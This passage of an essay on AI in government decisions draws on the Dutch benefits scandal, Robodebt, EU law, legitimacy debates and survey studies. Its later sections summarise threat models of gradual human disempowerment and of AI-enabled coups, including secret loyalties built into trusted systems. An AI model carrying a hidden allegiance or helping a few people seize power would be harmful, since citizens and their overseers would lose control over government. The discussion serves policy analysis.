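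The size of the debts came from the way people read the law. If a parent received €10,000 towards a childcare bill of €12,000 and couldn't show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share, the administration held that she had lost her right to the whole benefit and owed €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

Politicians had demanded a hard line after an earlier benefits fraud made the news in 2013. Staff stopped payments to whole groups of parents for using a childcare agency under suspicion, and refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they had labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The data protection authority found that staff had also used nationality in fraud investigations outside the risk model. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration,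 ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed, and the government resigned the following month.

Compassion alone could have done little for the parent with the missing €200, because officials had no lawful way to reduce her debt as the courts then read the law. It could have done more where staff had a choice, as with the labels and the group suspensions. But giving the same staff more discretion might have made things worse, since some were already using the discretion they had against parents of foreign origin. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence.

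Parents could appeal, but this was of little use while the court agreed with the administration. They needed a rule that let them win, such as a requirement to keep repayments in proportion to the mistake. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the administration, advised that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside. In December 2024 she became the state secretary responsible for putting the damage right.

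Australia's Robodebt scheme broke the law for years while officials avoided asking whether it was legal. A legal check might have stopped it in 2015. The Dutch scheme mostly followed the law as the highest court understood it, so most of its demands for repayment would have passed the same check.

### What European law covers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises, if that law also protects the person's interests. Green sees an obvious loophole in that an organisation can have a person sign whatever the computer produces.

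The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A human signature on the final decision is therefore not enough if the score strongly influenced it.

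The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, but this requirement is probably the weakest because people who know about the bias still show it.

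These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

None of these rules appears to cover national policymaking. Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling protect people from decisions about them as individuals, whereas a fuel scheme sets a rule for millions of households without naming any of them. The AI Act's list includes uses in courts, policing, migration and benefit claims, but not advice to ministers on what rules to make. It also includes systems meant to influence how people vote in elections and referendums, but not systems meant to persuade a cabinet.

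Once the scheme reached individual households, the rules would apply. A lodger whom a system refused the payment could rely on Article 22 and, later, on the AI Act's protections as well. European law therefore requires more human oversight when an official refuses one lodger than when ministers exclude all lodgers. Constitutions, parliaments and ordinary courts do constrain ministers, however, and Robodebt ended without any AI law because its income averaging broke existing social security law.

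### Remedies compared

An **independent first judgement** has the best experimental support. The minister or her officials write down which scheme they would choose, and why, before they see the model's answer. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite evidence that this improves how people use a system's advice. It takes time, and a minister who has written down her choice may defend it out of pride. In the invented case, she might correct more bad recommendations but also overturn more sound ones, so a ministry should measure both.

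**Requiring a reason for accepting** a model's recommendation addresses the penalty for refusing one. Allegheny County requires child-protection staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval when they override the county's algorithm. A rule like this makes agreeing easier than refusing unless staff must also give reasons for agreeing. Even then, an official can ask the model to write the reasons. A parliamentary committee could prevent this by questioning the minister in person, so that she has to explain the scheme herself.

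A second model might be a cheaper check than either of these, but models may defer too. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on another tool's assurances.

Trial periods show how a system performs before it reaches everyone, but Robodebt had a two-stage pilot in 2015 and the government expanded it anyway. A trial protects people only if the government states beforehand what result would end it and lets someone outside the department check the figures. Comparing a few hundred notices with people's payslips would have shown that averaging their income produced debts they didn't owe.

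An **expiry date** can apply to a scheme that is already running. Parliament could provide that a system's authority lapses after two years unless members vote to renew it. If Robodebt's authority had expired in mid-2018, members would have had to vote again to keep it, with the ombudsman's report and the Senate inquiry's findings available to them. Renewal can become routine, though. The law should let existing payments continue if the system's authority ends, or members will feel forced to renew it.

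Green would put the main check before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to show in a written report that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that people can oversee it, using experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the work. It could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved the report. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already votes on surveillance technology in much this way. Green would also leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or wholly to people, even when the algorithm is trustworthy. National policy clearly needs that kind of discretion.

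This would be excessive for a tool that summarises reports, but it makes more sense for one that ranks a government's options. Unlike the other remedies, it lets elected members refuse the system before anyone depends on it.

The other safeguards all depend on a **tested ability to work without the system**, because a minister can't refuse advice that her ministry is unable to replace. The control that Fourie and colleagues recommend includes keeping this ability, but a written plan doesn't prove that it exists. A ministry could test it by switching the system off for one week a year, without warning, and having officials estimate the cost of two fuel schemes and brief the minister on them. The exercise would be slow and somewhat embarrassing, but if officials couldn't do it, the minister would know that she had not been free to reject the system's last recommendation.

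## Who answers for the decision, and would the public accept it?

Suppose a ministry passes that test every year. Its officials can work out the cost of a fuel scheme without the AI system, but the system's record is so much better than theirs that parliament considers letting it set the payment alone. An opponent could accept that the record is accurate and still object that a computer has no right to decide what people must pay and receive.

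### Knowing better and the right to rule

Philosophers have had a similar argument about human experts. Epistocracy is government by the people who know most. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, summarises how the American philosopher David Estlund thinks a concern for good results can lead to it:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by those outcomes.
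2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold all or most of the authority.
4. So a society's decisions are more likely to be legitimate if an expert elite makes them.

Estlund rejects this conclusion. He holds that a government must justify how it makes decisions, using reasons that the people affected can understand and accept. Experts may be unable to give such reasons, and people may reasonably distrust an elite that claims to know best. Knowledge also doesn't confer authority in ordinary life. A doctor may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to control his diet.

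Danaher makes a parallel argument about algocracy:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in those decisions and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher expects governments to adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and people to gradually lose their understanding of how decisions are made. He isn't worried here about computers seizing power. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. Citizens could likewise know that a tax system looks for evaders without knowing why it picked them. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than this. They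 don't have to follow every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision that coerces them.

A weighted sum with published scores and weights easily meets this standard. A pensioner can see that savings counted for 0.3 and hardship for 0.5, and she can object to those weights. A large language model may not meet it, because its explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

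Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. Courts and citizens would need experts to interpret the system, and those experts could become the elite that Estlund warned about. He also considers giving everyone a private AI assistant to explain public systems, which is much easier to imagine now than when he wrote. But people would depend on whoever built the assistant, and they might defer to the assistant itself. He notes that in chess teams that pair a person with a computer, top-ranked players may even be at a disadvantage because they second-guess the computer too often.

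Even so, he doesn't want governments to reject algorithms outright. They can help an understaffed tax agency find evaders, and they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He regards the loss of understanding as a serious drawback to weigh against these benefits. If *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* is right that opacity matters because it leads to violations of people's rights, then enforceable rights to reasons and appeals would make that drawback considerably less serious.

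### Institutions that people obey without understanding

People already obey institutions whose reasoning they can't follow. Few borrowers could reproduce the forecast behind a rise in interest rates, and few defendants understand every rule of evidence, but most people accept that central banks and courts may make such decisions. Danaher replies that deferring to experts is a compromise we should probably overcome if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and citizens. Calling it a compromise concedes a lot, because a compromise people have lived with for generations can't make an institution illegitimate.

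A stronger answer is that other people can check these institutions. Typically, the law sets a central bank's task and its governor explains its decisions in public. Outside economists can test its forecasts with their own models. Courts publish the reasons for their rulings, higher courts can overturn those rulings, and parliament can often change the law. A borrower who can't follow a central bank's reasoning can rely on people who understand it and have no reason to protect the bank.

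Parliament could give a decision system similar limits. An act could let it set the winter fuel payment between £200 and £400, state the objective and the weights, require published reasons, and end the power after two years. The system's authority would then come from an elected parliament rather than from its superior knowledge, which largely answers Estlund's objection. This works much less well for broad powers. If the act required the system to "promote the welfare of the nation", nobody could check whether it was complying, because the act would leave nearly all the value judgements to the system.

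### Can parliament take the power back?

Parliamentary authorisation is reassuring mainly because parliament can withdraw it. Parliament can repeal the act with one vote, but it would then need people who know how to make the decision.

Suppose a ministry has 40 analysts who can cost a benefit scheme, and needs at least ten to do the work properly. It hands the work to an AI system, and 15% of the analysts leave each year without being replaced. About 18 analysts remain after five years, and only nine after nine years. Parliament could still legally withdraw the system's authority in the tenth year, but the ministry couldn't then design a payment for that winter. If the authority were due to expire, members would probably renew it, whatever they thought of the system.

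Universities, opposition parties and independent budget offices could fill the gap if they kept training people who can challenge a ministry's figures. But they have the same incentive to let a model do the work, and if they use the ministry's model, they can no longer provide a separate check.

The loss can begin before the system takes over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A student who thinks ministries will soon stop hiring analysts will study something else, so there may be few recruits if parliament later wants to rebuild the team.

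This is a small part of their argument, which concerns whole societies:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
2. Competition will push firms and governments to replace people with AI wherever it does better, and those that hold back will lose out to those that don't.
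3. The systems will then have less reason to serve people. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits, instead of on its citizens' labour, has little incentive to ensure that they are represented.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to shape laws and public opinion.
5. People could therefore lose control of their societies permanently, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

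Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in human extinction or something similar, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They believe people underestimate the danger because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without its people. In the United States, for example, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out conflict. He argues that it shows societies "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", and that it includes the feedback that makes things worse but not the feedback that would slow them down. People also react to what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over might organise against it long before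 it could. Jedlička calls such a social upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from these reactions as well as from the technology itself.

The point about taxes is also open to doubt. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Votes can give people influence that their labour doesn't, as long as elections remain free and somebody has to carry out the result.

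These objections make a quiet, unopposed decline much less likely, but they don't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered that people might notice and coordinate, but argued that pressures from different areas would make this difficult. Opponents have the most leverage while the government still needs their work, taxes and skills. A parliament that wants to be able to withdraw a system's authority should therefore practise doing so early, in one narrow field, while there are still enough analysts to take over its work.

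### Who answers when a policy fails

If a minister's fuel scheme leaves lodgers without heat, parliament can question her and voters can remove her, so she has a reason to ask about lodgers beforehand. Parliament can also switch off an AI system or order its makers to retrain it, which may well prevent the same mistake from happening again. But as far as anyone knows, the system has no career or reputation it wants to protect, so the threat gives it no reason to take care. The lodgers still need someone who can explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences.

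The person who is blamed may have had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and the water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

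Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators' actions did make the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. The designers had built a control room that gave the operators misleading information. Elish doesn't claim the operators did nothing wrong, but she objects that the blame fell on them while the people who had created the conditions for their mistake stayed largely out of view.

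The same could happen in a ministry. Suppose a junior official has to approve 200 regional fuel budgets from an AI system in each eight-hour day, which gives her a little over two minutes for each. One budget leaves out a town with many lodgers. Her name is on the approval, so an inquiry could easily conclude that she failed to check it, although she didn't choose the data, the objective or the workload.

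Several people and bodies above her could answer instead:

| Who answers | What they control | What can happen to them | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Whether to use the system, and for what aim | Parliament questions her, and she may lose her post | She may have moved on before the harm appears |
| Department | The data, the testing and the staff who check results | Auditors and courts investigate, and senior officials may lose their jobs | Responsibility spreads across many people, and taxpayers pay any compensation |
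| Supplier | The model and its updates | It may owe damages or lose the contract | Voters can't remove it, and it can say that it delivered what the government ordered |

Each party should answer for what it controls. If the minister set an objective that ignored lodgers, she is at fault. If the department used records that omitted them, its head should explain why. If an update changed the forecasts without warning, the supplier should be liable. But an inquiry can take years to establish which of these happened, and meanwhile each party can blame the other two. An act that delegates a decision to AI should therefore name one minister who answers to parliament for the result, whoever caused the error. A minister who inherits the system can ask parliament to suspend it, which the junior official can't, though the rule may still seem harsh on her.

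### Who governs through the system

Anyone who controls the system's objective, data or updates can change policy. In the earlier comparison of fuel schemes, a small change in the weight on savings changed which scheme ranked first. A supplier could make such a change in an update, perhaps unintentionally, and alter national policy without a vote. An official could change policy just as quietly by removing lodgers from the records. Wiener worried about the people behind the machine, and Albania's criminal investigation into officials at the agency that built Diella shows why it matters who those people are.

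Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, take this concern to its extreme. Even dictators depend on other people today, *AI-enabled coups* points out, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse. If AI systems became better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, a leader might no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues identify three risks:

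- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody could build a hidden allegiance into a system that others trust and use.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

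The argument depends on capabilities well beyond those needed to choose a fuel scheme, and a system that sets payments doesn't command an army. A plotter would also face rivals with AI systems of their own. Human staff haven't been a dependable safeguard either. Colleen Taylor in Australia and Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands both recognised that something was wrong and told their superiors, but the schemes carried on. Still, a department staffed by obedient AI systems might have no one who would notice a problem and object.

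Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing advanced systems more widely also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. For ordinary policy, buying from several suppliers is easier to defend. If two companies' systems recommend different fuel schemes, a minister at least learns there is something to investigate, and neither company can change policy alone by updating its product.

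### What people have told researchers

The public's answers depend heavily on what researchers ask. A 2019 survey by IE University's Center for the Governance of Change found that 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". A 2023 German survey, cited in *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), found that about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. These figures don't show a fall in support, because the surveys covered different populations and asked different questions.

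Lünich and colleagues instead asked about a specific policy, the choice of sites for wind turbines. Between 22 July and 3 August 2022, they surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant read that either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites and that a regional authority made the final decision. The AI system used geographical and technical data, as well as data on how well local people would accept the sites.

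Participants then rated statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process" from 1 to 5. The version with the citizens' council scored about 0.2 points higher on people's chance to take part. The researchers found no significant difference in how fair and appropriate the process seemed, how likely it was to achieve its goals, or whether participants accepted the decision. Some participants also read a statement by the economics minister that presented energy as a matter of national security, which made no significant difference to their answers.

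The results seem to suggest that Germans hardly mind AI advice when people make the final decision. The experiment compared the AI system with a citizens' council, which few planning decisions use, so the small gap may reflect the council's openness more than any dislike of AI. A comparison with ordinary officials might have favoured the AI system. The experiment didn't test a system that decides alone.

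Two of the same researchers had done that in an online experiment in April 2019. They recruited 572 people from a German volunteer panel, which was not representative of the population, and gave them a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. One group read that politicians decided, another that AI decided alone, and a third that AI made suggestions that politicians then passed.

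| Aspect of the decision | Politicians alone | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | No clear difference from AI advice | No clear difference from politicians alone | Lowest |
| Expected success, out of 5 | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.15 |
| Acceptance of the decision | No clear difference from AI advice | No clear difference from politicians alone | Lowest |

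The researchers had expected participants to rate AI higher on results. Participants read that the system used all available data to deliver optimal results, but they still rated it less likely than politicians to achieve the budget's goals. That gap was fairly small, and the difference between AI alone and AI with politicians was too small to be reliable. Participants weren't enthusiastic about the politicians either, rating the existing process only 1.90 out of 5 on citizens' chance to take part.

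The two experiments offer much more support for AI that recommends than for AI that decides alone. However, both took place in Germany before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few participants could have had much experience of asking a language model for advice. Opinion may have changed a lot since then, in either direction.

### Why a yes in a survey is not consent

Telling a pollster that AI should make important decisions does not give anyone authority. Respondents may have different decisions in mind, such as traffic lights or taxes, and some may only mean that they are fed up with politicians. The question usually doesn't mention who sets the objective, who can change the system or how respondents could get rid of it, and they might answer differently if it did. Answering also has no consequences for them, whereas a real delegation could reduce their pensions.

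Consent requires a definite proposal and a real chance to refuse it. A party could publish its plan for the fuel payment before an election, including the weights, the limits, the minister who would answer for it and the date when the power would end. If the party won, parliament could debate and pass the plan. Not every citizen would have personally consented, which is true under any government, but opponents would have a fair chance to defeat the plan and another chance when it expired. The campaign would need safeguards, because a government could use a persuasive model to win votes for giving models more power.

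Public acceptance is also different from legitimacy. People may be content with a system that secretly favours its owners, or distrust one that parliament has properly authorised and can easily switch off. A government needs to take even mistaken distrust seriously, because households that don't trust the system may refuse to give it accurate information about their incomes and heating. Its fuel payments would then become less accurate.
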